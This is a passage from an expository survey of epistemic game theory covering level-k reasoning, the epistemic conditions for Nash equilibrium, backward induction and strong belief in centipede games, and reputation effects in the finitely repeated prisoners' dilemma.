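A level-1 player need not believe that the other player is rational. If the anchor in the undercutting game makes all numbers equally likely, a level-1 player assigns probability 1/5 to the dominated number 5, and so cannot believe that the other is rational. A level-2 player does believe that the other is rational, but is certain that the other doesn't believe the same of them. Brandenburger and colleagues show that whenever the anchor gives weight to a dominated action for each player, a *k*-type's belief in rationality stops at order *k* − 1 or earlier. If the anchor instead puts all its weight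 on a rationalizable action, choices at every level are consistent with common belief in rationality.

Players in the cognitive hierarchy model always assign some probability to level 0. When each level is half as common as the one below it, they assign a probability of less than one half to the other player reasoning at all. In the undercutting game, *p*-rationalizability with *p* = 1/2 would leave 1 to 4 as possible choices. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts 2 because it also specifies what a level-0 player will do, and the prediction has little support if that assumption is wrong.

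In both models, at least one player must also be mistaken, because Ann thinks that Bob is at a lower level than she is and Bob thinks the reverse. Under Liu and Ziegler's conditions, it is common belief that each player sees the other as the lower one, which is consistent but a little strange. Neither model allows a player to think the other is cleverer, as a novice facing a chess master plausibly could. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) look for such players in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*

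### A limit on thought or a belief about others

Ann may stop after two steps of reasoning because she cannot manage a third, or because she thinks Bob will take only one. According to *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023), researchers usually attribute departures from common belief in rationality to limited ability. In a survey of the level-*k* literature, Vincent Crawford, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Nagore Iriberri take the view that people stop mainly because they expect others to go no further.

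Liu and Ziegler's model formalizes the second view. All its players can reason through any number of steps, and the only reason a level-2 player behaves like someone who stops after two is that a third would make no difference.

Their table also shows that a limit on reasoning does not by itself produce level-*k* play. If Ann cannot reason beyond order 2, and nothing else is known about her, she may name 1, 2 or 3. To predict that she names 1, the theorist must also assume that she is certain Bob expects 3. Someone who favours the first view might answer that a person who runs out of steps starts from an obvious guess, works forward twice and acts, without surveying the remaining possibilities. That is plausible as psychology, but it still requires an assumption about Ann's belief, because she acts as though certain that Bob has taken exactly one step.

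The two explanations are probably connected, since a person who can follow only two steps will struggle to form beliefs about someone who takes five. They can also lead to the same choices. Liu points out that cognitive hierarchy play can follow from either an infinite or a short hierarchy of beliefs, so we cannot tell from observed behaviour which one a player has. Brandenburger and colleagues show that their results also hold for types whose beliefs stop at a finite order.

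Whether a player's level reflects her beliefs about her opponent or the limit of her own reasoning matters when circumstances change. In the undercutting game with the anchor on 5, a level-2 player names 3. If she is told that Bob also names 3, she needs only one further best reply to reach 2, which even a limited reasoner could manage. If she is told instead that Bob reasons exactly as she does, she has to work out for herself what he will name. She will then go a step further if her level came from a low opinion of Bob, but may not if she had reached her limit. Liu and Ziegler therefore object, in the 2026 revision of their paper, to summarising an experiment by a single distribution of levels, since a shift in that distribution between two settings may reflect changed beliefs or changed depth. According to Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, recent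 experiments suggest that beliefs are often the cause, though how generally this holds is still unclear.

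## Nash equilibrium without common belief in rationality

In a Nash equilibrium, unlike in level-*k* models, the players' expectations are consistent with each other. Economists long linked this consistency to common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, list more than a dozen works that do so. They show that equilibrium requires little belief in rationality but strong assumptions about the players' conjectures.

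With two players, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, or of mixtures of actions, that are best replies to each other. A mixture is a best reply exactly when every action it uses is one. The following game has three equilibria:

| | Bob chooses *c* | Bob chooses *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses *C* | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses *D* | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob can coordinate on either of two equilibria, (*C*, *c*) or (*D*, *d*). In the third equilibrium, Ann chooses *C* with probability 1/3 and Bob chooses *c* with probability 1/3, which makes both actions equally good for the other player.

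### Two players

Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will choose *d*, Bob is certain that Ann will choose *D*, and both are right. If both are also rational, their choices are an equilibrium, whatever each believes about the other's rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a case in this game where Ann thinks there is an even chance that Bob considers *C* and *D* equally likely. If Bob did believe that, he would expect to earn 1 from *c* and only ½ from *d*, so choosing *d* would be irrational. Ann therefore believes with probability ½ that Bob is irrational, but *D* is still her best reply to *d*.

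Players are rarely certain of each other's actions, so the main results concern conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger read the mixture in Bob's place as Ann's uncertainty about what he will do, even if he never randomizes. They prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player believes three things:

- The payoffs are those of the game in question.
- The other player is rational.
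- The other player's conjecture is the one that player in fact holds.

To prove the result, suppose Bob gives positive probability to one of Ann's actions. He is certain that she is rational and certain what her conjecture is, so that action must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same argument applies with Ann and Bob switched. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

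This argument uses only first-order belief in rationality, that is, each player's belief that the other is rational. The players' rationality would not be enough without that belief. Suppose that in the five-number undercutting game, Ann and Bob are each certain that the other will name 3, and each knows that the other expects this. Both are rational, so both name 2. But 3 is not a best reply to 3, so their conjectures are not an equilibrium, and each must think the other irrational.

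The theorem also allows the players to miscoordinate. If Ann and Bob hold the conjectures of the mixed equilibrium, she may choose *C* while he chooses *d*, and both get nothing.

Tan and Werlang earlier derived the two-player result from common knowledge of payoffs, conjectures and rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger require only that both players know each of these, not that they know the other knows them. The assumption about conjectures is still demanding, and they defend it with the example of a woman buying a car. She knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. He need not know that she knows. The assumption is plausible in a market with a long record, but less so for strangers playing an unfamiliar game.

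### Three or more players

With a third player, Carol, each conjecture covers the actions of two people, which creates two new problems. Ann and Bob may disagree about Carol, so no single mixture can represent what they both expect of her. Even if they agree, a player may think the other two players' choices are correlated.

Aumann and Brandenburger show the effect of correlation with a game in which Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Carol can take a safe 2, or bet that the coins match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing otherwise. Ann and Bob each think the other equally likely to show heads or tails, and both are certain that Carol will bet. Carol agrees with them about each coin separately but thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is worth 2¼ to her, so she takes it. Everyone's conjectures and rationality may be common knowledge. But in equilibrium Ann and Bob mix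 independently, so the bet is worth only 1½ and Carol should take the 2.

To exclude such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a common prior and common knowledge of the players' whole conjectures. Together with mutual knowledge of payoffs and of rationality, these assumptions yield a Nash equilibrium for any number of players. If Ann's conjecture is common knowledge, it is the same whichever action she takes. Under a common prior, her action is then statistically independent of the others' actions. The same holds for Bob and Carol, so all the players' choices are independent. Everyone also derives the same view of each player from the prior. Mutual knowledge of the conjectures, even to a high order, would not guarantee this.

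A theorist could instead simply assume that the players agree about one another and treat different players' choices as independent. Mutual knowledge of conjectures would then be enough, without a common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger have little interest in this version because they find it dubious to assume independence. Dekel and Siniscalchi regard the results for many players as negative because the results show how much the players have to agree on. In their view, "equilibrium behavior cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone", and learning may justify it better.

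### Polak's reply

None of these conditions includes common knowledge of rationality, but together they can imply it. Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, shows that they do in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge. A note in *Econometrica*, *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1999), followed.

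The reasoning is simple when the conjectures are common knowledge too. Because the players believe one another to be rational, every action to which anyone assigns positive probability is a best reply to the conjecture of the player who would take it. Anyone can check this from the payoffs and the conjectures, so it is also common knowledge, and common belief in rationality follows.

Most applied models assume that payoffs are common knowledge, so for three or more players, the conditions for Nash equilibrium usually imply common belief in rationality, even though they seemed to avoid assuming it.

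With two players, Aumann and Brandenburger require only mutual knowledge of the conjectures, so common belief in rationality can fail. Suppose that in the coordination game Ann is certain that Bob will choose *c*, Bob is certain that Ann will choose *C*, and each knows the other's conjecture and believes the other is rational. Ann may still think Bob believes that she will choose *C* while expecting him to choose *d*. She would then believe that he thinks she is irrational, but the conjectures would still form a Nash equilibrium.

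With more players, Polak's conclusion does not follow from the pairwise conditions of Bach and Tsakas. *Generalized Nash equilibrium without common belief in rationality* (Bach and Perea, 2020) likewise characterises equilibrium by conditions that neither assume nor imply common belief in rationality.

### Plausible actions and inheritance

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, do without beliefs about beliefs altogether. They take a two-player game and all its subgames, where a subgame is what remains when each player keeps only some of their actions. A solution assigns each player a non-empty set of plausible actions in every subgame, and it has to meet two conditions:

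- **Rationality:** in each subgame, some single belief about the opponent makes *all* of a player's plausible actions best replies.
- **Inheritance:** if the theorist discards only implausible actions, every plausible action stays plausible.

The belief used in the rationality condition may assign positive probability to any action available to the opponent in the subgame, however implausible, so the condition applies to each player separately. Inheritance connects the two players, because discarding Bob's implausible actions may change which of her own actions Ann can justify.

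Rationality can be weakened to require only that some belief justify each plausible action, and different actions may rely on different beliefs. In the five-number undercutting game, no belief justifies 5, so 5 is implausible and can be removed for both players. By inheritance, any action that is plausible in the full game remains plausible when only the numbers 1 to 4 are left. No belief justifies 4 in this smaller game, so 4 is not plausible in the full game either. The remaining deletions follow in the same way. Brandl and Brandt prove that in every two-player game this reasoning leaves only rationalizable actions. They also prove that the rationalizable sets satisfy weakened rationality and inheritance, so these sets are the largest solution satisfying both.

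Suppose again that all of a player's plausible actions must be best replies to the same belief. If we discard only Bob's implausible actions, Ann's plausible actions stay plausible, so they are all best replies to a single belief *q* about Bob's plausible actions. If we instead discard only Ann's implausible actions from the original game, Bob's plausible actions are all best replies to a single belief *p* about Ann's plausible actions. Each belief is a mixture of plausible actions, so *p* uses only best replies to *q* and *q* uses only best replies to *p*, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

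The plausible sets must contain every action played with positive probability in this equilibrium (its support), and they can contain only best replies to the equilibrium. In almost all games, the support includes every best reply, so the plausible actions are exactly those in the support. The result doesn't determine the probabilities of these actions or require anyone to randomize.

### Several solutions, or none

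In the coordination game, the plausible actions may be *C* and *c*, *D* and *d*, or all four, corresponding to the three equilibria. Brandl and Brandt regard the choice among them as a matter of convention. The conditions exclude *C* with *d* as a solution, because *C* is no longer a best reply once the theorist discards *c*. But the solution with all four actions still allows that mismatch, so it predicts no more than rationalizability does.

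Other games have no solution at all. Brandl and Brandt give this example, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob: column 1 | Bob: column 2 | Bob: column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: row 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Ann: row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ann: row 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann: row 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

If we remove row 4, row 3 strictly dominates row 2. Column 1 is then Bob's best choice and row 1 is Ann's, so only row 1 and column 1 are plausible. If we remove row 3 instead, row 4 strictly dominates row 1. Column 2 then becomes Bob's best choice and row 2 is Ann's best reply, so only row 2 and column 2 are plausible.

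Both results carry over to the subgame with rows 1 and 2 and all three columns, because reaching it removes only implausible actions in each case. By inheritance, columns 1 and 2 must both be plausible in this subgame. But column 1 is at least as good as column 3 only if row 1 has a probability of at least a half, and column 2 is at least as good as column 3 only if row 1 has a probability of at most a third. No single belief supports both columns, so no solution satisfies the two conditions. This remains true if the payoffs change slightly.

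The full game nevertheless has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which Ann mixes rows 3 and 4 and Bob mixes columns 1 and 2. The contradiction arises only in subgames without row 3 or row 4, the rows Ann uses in equilibrium. A theorist interested only in the full game could apply the conditions only to the subgames reached by discarding implausible actions. The argument for equilibrium would still work, and the support of any equilibrium would satisfy the restricted conditions. This would solve the problem of existence but not the problem of choosing among several equilibria.

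### Zero-sum games

Both problems disappear in almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brandl and Brandt call a zero-sum game generic if, in every subgame, a mixture of *k* actions never has more than *k* best replies. Every subgame of a generic zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium, and the supports of these equilibria form the only solution that satisfies rationality and inheritance.

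For an illustration, let Bob pay Ann these amounts:

| | Bob chooses *L* | Bob chooses *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses *T* | 4 | 0 |
| Ann chooses *M* | 3 | 2 |
| Ann chooses *B* | 0 | 4 |

All five actions are rationalizable. *T* is best against *L*, *M* against an even mixture, and *B* against *R*, while Bob prefers *L* against *B* and *R* against *T*. But *T* cannot be plausible. If only *L* were plausible for Bob, Ann would have to choose *T*, and he would then prefer *R*. If only *R* were plausible, she would have to choose *B*, and he would prefer *L*. So both of Bob's actions are plausible, and some mixture of Ann's plausible actions must make them equally good for him. *R* is better for him against both *T* and *M*, so *B* must be one of her plausible actions. No belief makes both *T* and *B* best replies, because *M* is better than both whenever they are equally good, so her plausible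 actions are *M* and *B*. In the equilibrium, Ann chooses *M* with probability 4/5, Bob chooses *L* with probability 2/5, and her expected payoff is 2.4.

Brandl and Brandt also prove a version for symmetric games that considers only subgames in which both players keep the same actions. It applies if each of these subgames has a unique equilibrium. Each equilibrium then uses an odd number of actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

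### Has the assumption about others gone?

Brandl and Brandt say that their justification does not require mutual knowledge of rationality. They also describe inheritance as something the players mutually understand, and write that it can "take over the role of common knowledge of rationality". The undercutting game shows how closely inheritance fills that role. Ann's only reason to name 4 is that Bob might name 5. Once 5 is discarded, she has no reason to name 4, so a solution that counts 4 as plausible for her violates inheritance. To satisfy inheritance, she must treat an implausible action as if Bob did not have it, just as she would if she were certain he was rational. Each further deletion requires another use of inheritance, much as it would otherwise require another order of belief.

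Inheritance is still not the same as belief in rationality. The solution that counts every action as plausible satisfies inheritance, so inheritance alone implies nothing about how players reason. It also doesn't specify why players ignore implausible actions, which they might do out of custom or experience.

Players who reason from an anchor can violate inheritance even if they are rational. Brandl and Brandt consider players who choose best replies to the belief that the opponent's available actions are equally likely, as level-1 players do with a uniform anchor. In one of their games, if Ann chooses the first row, Bob pays her 1 in the first column and 2 in the second. If she chooses the second row, he pays her 4 in the first column and −2 in the second. Ann chooses the first row and Bob the second column. If the theorist discards Ann's second row, Bob switches to the first column, because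 he can no longer win 2 from Ann in the second column and would pay her less in the first.

The requirement of a single belief also excludes choices that can be rational. In the game with *T*, *M* and *B*, suppose Ann thinks Bob will choose *L*, a plausible action for him, with probability 0.9. *T* then earns her 3.6 on average and *M* only 2.9, so she rationally chooses *T*. The solution excludes *T* because it applies one belief to everything she might plausibly do. An observer who is unsure what Ann believes has no obvious reason to accept that restriction. In Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, the restriction follows from Bob's knowing her conjecture. Brandl and Brandt's two conditions thus replace the assumptions about rationality and conjectures more than they remove them, though the new conditions are easier to state and require no hierarchy of beliefs.

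### What players can expect to earn

A different weakening for zero-sum games concerns payoffs instead of actions. The value of such a game, 2.4 in this example, is the average payoff that Ann can guarantee herself and that Bob can prevent her from exceeding. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze showed in 2008 that this value is the only payoff Ann can expect if there is a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. Hellman reaches the same conclusion in *Weakly rational expectations* (2013) without assuming even mutual knowledge of rationality.

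Hellman replaces the common prior with an action-consistent distribution, a concept that Paulo Barelli introduced in 2009. Under this probability distribution over states, each player's beliefs about everyone's actions are right on average, though beliefs about the others' types may be wrong. Players must be rational in every state that has positive probability under the distribution, but they may doubt one another's rationality. In Hellman's example, one type of Bob gives probability ¼ to an irrational type of Ann that has probability zero under the distribution. His forecast of her actions is still accurate on average because other errors in his beliefs about her types offset this one.

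A rational Ann never expects less than the value, 2.4, since she could guarantee that much, and a rational Bob never expects to pay more. Because both players' beliefs about actions are accurate on average, the average of what Ann expects to receive equals the average of what Bob expects to pay. Both averages must therefore be 2.4, and so must the expectation of every type with positive probability. This argument doesn't depend on what either player thinks of the other's rationality, but it does rule out the Ann who expects 3.6 from *T*. If she and Bob are both rational, their beliefs about actions cannot both be accurate on average.

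## Games in which players move in turn

In the games discussed so far, the players choose once, without seeing one another's choices, so they learn nothing during play that could change what they think of each other. When players move in turn, Bob may see Ann make a move he was certain she would not make. If he was certain because he believed she was rational, he has to decide whether he still believes it. A theorist cannot predict his next move without assuming what he will decide, and often cannot predict Ann's first move either, since she may have thought about how he would react.

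### A three-move game

Ann and Bob take turns, and at each turn the player can take, which ends the game, or pass:

| Move | Player | If the player takes | If the player passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ann gets 1, Bob 0 | Bob moves next |
| 2 | Bob | Ann gets 0, Bob 2 | Ann moves next |
| 3 | Ann | Ann gets 3, Bob 1 | Ann gets 2, Bob 4 |

Game theorists call longer games of this kind centipede games. Backward induction starts at the last move, where Ann would take because she prefers 3 to 2. Bob expects this, so he would take at his move, since taking gives him 2 and passing gives him 1. Ann expects that, so she takes at once and gets 1 instead of 0. Both players would be better off if the game reached the third move, whatever Ann did there.

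Fairly modest doubts undermine this reasoning. If Bob passes with probability *q*, then passing first and taking at the end earns Ann 3*q* on average. This is more than the 1 she gets by taking immediately if *q* is above 1/3. If Ann, having passed once, passes again with probability *r*, then passing earns Bob (1 − *r*) + 4*r*, or 1 + 3*r*, on average. This is more than the 2 he gets by taking if *r* is above 1/3. Bob therefore passes only if he thinks there is a fair chance that Ann will choose 2 over 3. Ann can pass without thinking anybody irrational, as long as she thinks Bob may doubt her rationality.

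A plan specifies what a player will do at each of their moves, except those that the plan itself prevents. Ann has three plans (take at once, pass and then take, pass twice) and Bob has two. If both had to commit to a plan before the game, deleting strictly dominated actions would remove only Ann's plan to pass twice. That plan earns her 0 if Bob takes and 2 if he passes, while a mixture of taking at once with probability 1/4 and passing and then taking with probability 3/4 earns her 1/4 and 2½. Bob's plan to pass survives because he may be certain that Ann will take at once, in which case his plan makes no difference. But if Ann passes, he may wish he had not committed to a plan.

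### What a pass can mean

The backward-induction argument assumes that Bob believes Ann is rational when he moves, but he moves only after she has passed, which by the same argument a rational Ann would not do. Common belief in rationality cannot hold at that point. If it did, Bob would expect Ann to take at the end, so he would take, and he would think that she had foreseen this. But then she would have expected nothing from passing, and a rational Ann would not have passed. Bob can still believe that she is rational, but only if he thinks she misjudged him. Dekel and Gul report Philip Reny's proof that, except in a rare class of games, rationality cannot be common belief at every relevant point.

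They also describe an impossibility result by the economist Kaushik Basu, who asked for a theory of play with four properties:

- Rational players maximise their payoff at every move.
- They believe their opponents rational until they see a move that no rational player would make.
- After such a move, they rule out nothing that the opponent might do.
- The theory allows any course of action that might earn as much as one it already allows.

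Suppose the theory predicts that Ann takes at once. If she passes instead, Bob concludes that she is irrational, so he may pass too. Since passing might therefore earn her 3, the theory has to allow it. But if the theory allows her to pass, Bob still believes she is rational after she does, so he takes and she gets nothing. Therefore, no theory has all four properties. The argument treats any move the theory rules out as proof of irrationality, though a rational player might make such a move because of a mistaken belief about the opponent.

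Dekel and Siniscalchi state the alternatives exactly by giving each player a separate belief at every point in the game. If Bob gave a point positive probability beforehand, he derives his belief there from his earlier one by conditional probability. If he gave it probability zero, he may adopt any belief that fits what he has seen, and he updates that belief the same way until the next surprise. A plan is rational if it is a best reply to the player's belief at each move the plan can reach. For example, if Bob starts out thinking that Ann is equally likely to take at once or to pass and then take, he becomes certain after a pass that she will take at the end. If he starts out certain that she will take at once, then after a pass he may believe anything about her last move.

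### Rationality believed only at the start

In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath examined what follows if players are rational and hold common belief in rationality at the start of the game, but may believe anything after a surprise. In the three-move game, these assumptions rule out only Ann passing twice. She may take immediately or pass and then take, and Bob may take or pass.

Suppose Bob begins with all the beliefs behind backward induction. He is certain that Ann will take at once because she expects him to take, and so on. When she passes, he concludes that she is irrational and likely to pass again, so he passes. Ann foresaw this, and she now takes 3. Both players were rational and held common belief in rationality when the game began, but Bob had false beliefs about Ann.

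This can happen only if Bob is surprised. If he had given any chance to her passing and then taking, while still believing her rational, he would have expected her to take at the end and so would have taken on his own turn.

Ben-Porath's condition gives the same predictions as the two-step procedure for common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 (weak deletion once, then repeated strict deletion), at least in games without ties where players see all earlier moves. In this game, the first step removes Ann's strategy of passing twice and the second removes nothing. Certainty about rationality, if a surprising move can overturn it, therefore has the same effect as near-certainty in a simultaneous game that players are rational and cautious. Dekel and Gul regard Ben-Porath's condition as the most natural way to apply common belief in rationality when players move in turn. Its prediction here is weak,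 since it allows three of the game's four endings.

### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's objection

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. His theorem assumes that players are rational at every move, including moves nobody expects to reach. In a three-move centipede game, Ann would take at the last move. Bob knows this, so he must plan to take at the second. Ann knows that, so she takes at the first, which leaves only the backward-induction plans.

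The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that Aumann's theorem assesses Bob's plan using what he knows when Ann takes immediately, not what he would believe if she passed. If her passing would make Bob stop believing that she is rational, he can rationally plan to pass as well. Dekel and Siniscalchi likewise note that Aumann's model does not explicitly include how players revise their beliefs.

In the three-move game, allowing for this changes Bob's plan but not the outcome. If rationality is common knowledge and Ann passes, Bob must still know that she is rational, because knowledge cannot be false. He then takes, and she knew that he would, so passing was not rational for her. Ann therefore takes at once, and only Bob's plan is left open, since he never gets to move.

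In other games the outcome changes too. Suppose Ann can stop the game with 2 for each player. If she goes on, Bob can stop it with 1 for each, and if he goes on, Ann chooses between 0 for each and 3 for each. By backward induction both go on, and they get 3 each. But suppose that if Ann went on, Bob would take it as a sign that she is irrational and likely to choose 0, and so he would stop. If Ann knows this, she stops first and they get 2 each, even though neither acts irrationally and both may know that.

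Whether Aumann or Stalnaker is right depends on the question. Aumann's theorem is correct for players whose knowledge of one another stays fixed at every hypothetical move. But predicting how a player responds to an unexpected move requires a model in which that move can change the player's beliefs.

A different assumption restores the backward-induction plans without appealing to knowledge. Whatever has happened so far, each player believes that the others will choose well from now on, believes that they believe the same, and so on. Bob then treats Ann's pass as a slip that carries no information about her next move. Stalnaker derived a similar condition from the assumption that players treat an opponent's past and future choices as independent. Treating them as independent is reasonable when the opponent may press the wrong button, but less convincing when the opponent had plenty of time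 to think.

### Strong belief in rationality

In 2002, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi assumed that players treat surprising moves as deliberate whenever they can. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at every point in the game where it could still be true. For example, Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he keeps believing it until she makes a move that is not part of any rational plan.

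Common strong belief in rationality leads to another elimination procedure. In each round, the theorist keeps the plans that are best replies to beliefs of a certain kind. At every move that some of the opponent's surviving plans could have led to, the player must be certain that the opponent is following one of them. If none could have led there, the player falls back on the plans that survived the latest earlier round that can explain the move. In the three-move game, this happens:

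| Round | Ann's remaining plans | Bob's remaining plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take at once; pass, then take | Take; pass |
| 2 | Take at once; pass, then take | Take |
| 3 | Take at once | Take |

A rational Ann might pass at first if she expected Bob to pass, but she would then take at the end. So when Bob sees her pass, he concludes that she would take on her next move, and he takes before she can. Ann expects this and takes on her first move. If she passes anyway, Bob can no longer believe that she foresaw his reasoning, but he can still believe that she is rational, which is enough reason for him to take.

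The outcome is the same as under backward induction, but Bob reasons from Ann's earlier move instead of ignoring it. Dekel and Siniscalchi report that common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game without ties where players see all earlier moves, provided the type structure is complete. The plans may differ, however, as in one of Reny's games. The following payoffs have the same structure:

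| Move | Player | If the player takes | If the player passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ann gets 2, Bob 0 | Bob moves next |
| 2 | Bob | Ann gets 0, Bob 1 | Ann moves next |
| 3 | Ann | Ann gets 1, Bob 0 | Bob moves next |
| 4 | Bob | Ann gets 0, Bob 3 | Ann gets 3, Bob 2 |

By backward induction, each player would take at every move. But Ann can earn 2 by taking at once, and at most 1 by passing first and taking at the third move. So if she passes and is rational, she must be hoping for the 3 she would get if Bob passed at the end, and she will pass again at the third move. Bob should therefore pass at the second move and take at the fourth, which earns him 3. Ann foresees that he will never let her have her 3, so she takes at once. The game ends as backward induction predicts, but Bob plans to pass at the second move rather than take.

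When some moves are simultaneous, strong belief can also select one outcome where backward induction allows several. Suppose Ann can leave with 3 or enter a game in which she and Bob each choose *B* or *S* without seeing the other's choice. If both choose *B*, Ann gets 5 and Bob 1. If both choose *S*, Ann gets 1 and Bob 5. Otherwise they get nothing. After she enters, both matching outcomes are equilibria, and if Ann expects both to choose *S*, she leaves. But entering and choosing *S* earns her at most 1, so a rational Ann who enters must intend to choose *B*. Bob infers this and chooses *B*, so she enters and gets 5. Game theorists call such inferences from past choices to future ones forward induction.

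The argument works only if Bob can imagine a rational Ann who enters. Suppose instead that the players commonly believe that Ann expects Bob to choose *S*. A rational Ann then leaves, and if she enters anyway, no rational plan explains it. Bob may then believe anything, including that she will choose *S*, so he may choose *S* himself. Leaving is now consistent with common strong belief in rationality, which it was not before. Extra restrictions on beliefs can only remove actions from the rationalizable set in a simultaneous game, but under strong belief they can bring back excluded plans, because they leave fewer rational explanations for a surprising move. Theorists who use strong belief therefore have to state any other beliefs they assume the players share.

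De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, adds the assumption that players are cautious, meaning that they never rule out any plan completely. They treat each plan in the set they believe in as infinitely more likely than any plan outside it, for as long as the observed moves allow. The plans that survive are those left after repeatedly deleting weakly dominated plans. In the three-move game, this deletes Ann's plan to pass twice, then Bob's plan to pass, and then Ann's plan to pass once.

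### A small chance of an irrational opponent

Strong belief starts from certainty that Ann is rational. In a different model, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that she is an irrational player who always passes, Ann knows this, and the two play an equilibrium. If a rational Ann never passed, Bob would conclude from a pass that she was irrational. He would then pass, so a rational Ann would want to pass too. If a rational Ann always passed, Bob would learn nothing from a pass, and a 10% chance is not enough to make him pass. In equilibrium, a rational Ann passes with probability 2/9. The overall chance of a pass is then 10% + 90% × 2/9, or 30%, and a third of all passes come from the irrational Ann. This makes Bob indifferent between passing and not passing. He passes a third of the time, which makes a rational Ann indifferent too. Passing is three times as frequent as it would be if only the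 irrational Ann passed, because a rational Ann benefits from being mistaken for an irrational one.

In a longer game the effect is much larger. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game in which two players simultaneously cooperate or defect in each of *N* rounds, and see the choices after each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 for the round, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. *a* + *b* is less than 2, so taking turns to exploit each other is worse than cooperating. Defecting is best in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperating in the round before can't be rewarded, and by backward induction rational players defect in every round.

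Now suppose Bob gives a small probability δ to Ann's being able to play only tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies Bob's previous choice. The players are in a sequential equilibrium. They choose best replies at every point, given the equilibrium strategies, and update their beliefs by conditional probability where possible. Let *q* be the probability that Bob currently gives to tit-for-tat, and *n* the number of rounds left. The argument for cooperation runs as follows:

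1. If Ann ever does something tit-for-tat would not do, Bob knows that she is rational, and both defect from then on.
2. If Bob has just defected, a rational Ann defects too. Cooperating would reveal her, and defecting pays more in the current round.
3. If Bob has just cooperated, he can expect more than *qn* + *b* by cooperating until Ann defects and defecting ever after. If he has just defected, he has to accept *b* once to restore cooperation, which still leaves him at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.
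4. By playing tit-for-tat herself, a rational Ann ends up at most *a* − *b* behind Bob. She can therefore expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.
5. If Bob has just cooperated and Ann defects, she gets at most *a* now and nothing later. If she cooperates, she gets at least *b* now and *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* later. Cooperating is better whenever *n* exceeds (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

Until about (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ rounds remain, a rational Ann therefore behaves exactly like tit-for-tat. Bob learns nothing from her choices, so his probability stays at δ. He may be almost sure that she is only pretending, but during this phase he is in effect playing against tit-for-tat. If he defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he gets *a* + *b* over two rounds instead of 2. Each round in which he defects costs him at least *c*, the smaller of 2 − *a* − *b* and 1, so he cannot afford to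 do it often. Ann answers each of his defections with one of her own. The total number of rounds in which anybody defects is at most

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ + 2(2*a* − 5*b* + 2δ)/(δ*c*).

This bound does not depend on the length of the game. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, it is 236 rounds when δ = 10% and 2,306 when δ = 1%. If no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain when δ = 10%, or more than 703 when δ = 1%. These bounds do not guarantee any cooperation in a game of ten rounds, but Kreps and colleagues stress that they are loose. For example, if Ann is certain to play tit-for-tat, the bound on when defection can begin still allows it in the last ten rounds, although Bob would defect only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated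 Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

Cooperation can last even when Bob knows that Ann is rational, if she is not sure that he knows. She still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he acts as if deceived because he gains from it. The same can happen when the only doubt is of a higher order, such as whether Ann knows that Bob knows. As long as it is not common knowledge that Ann is free to do something other than tit-for-tat, cooperation can last until near the end of the game.

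Whether a small doubt about rationality leads to cooperation depends on what the irrational player would do. Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection, so a rational player has reason to imitate it. In another version, a player suspects that the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If both players have this doubt, long cooperation is one equilibrium, but there are also equilibria without it. If only one does, both defect throughout. A small doubt about rationality therefore does not by itself justify predicting cooperation. The players must also share a suitable idea of what an irrational opponent would do, and each must know the other's equilibrium strategy.

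Doubts about rationality are only one possible explanation for cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

### Which belief to give up first

Players often begin with a belief about what an opponent will do, perhaps based on an announcement or a custom. A surprising move may be compatible with this belief and with the belief that the opponent is rational, but not with both together. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, studies which of the two beliefs the player gives up.

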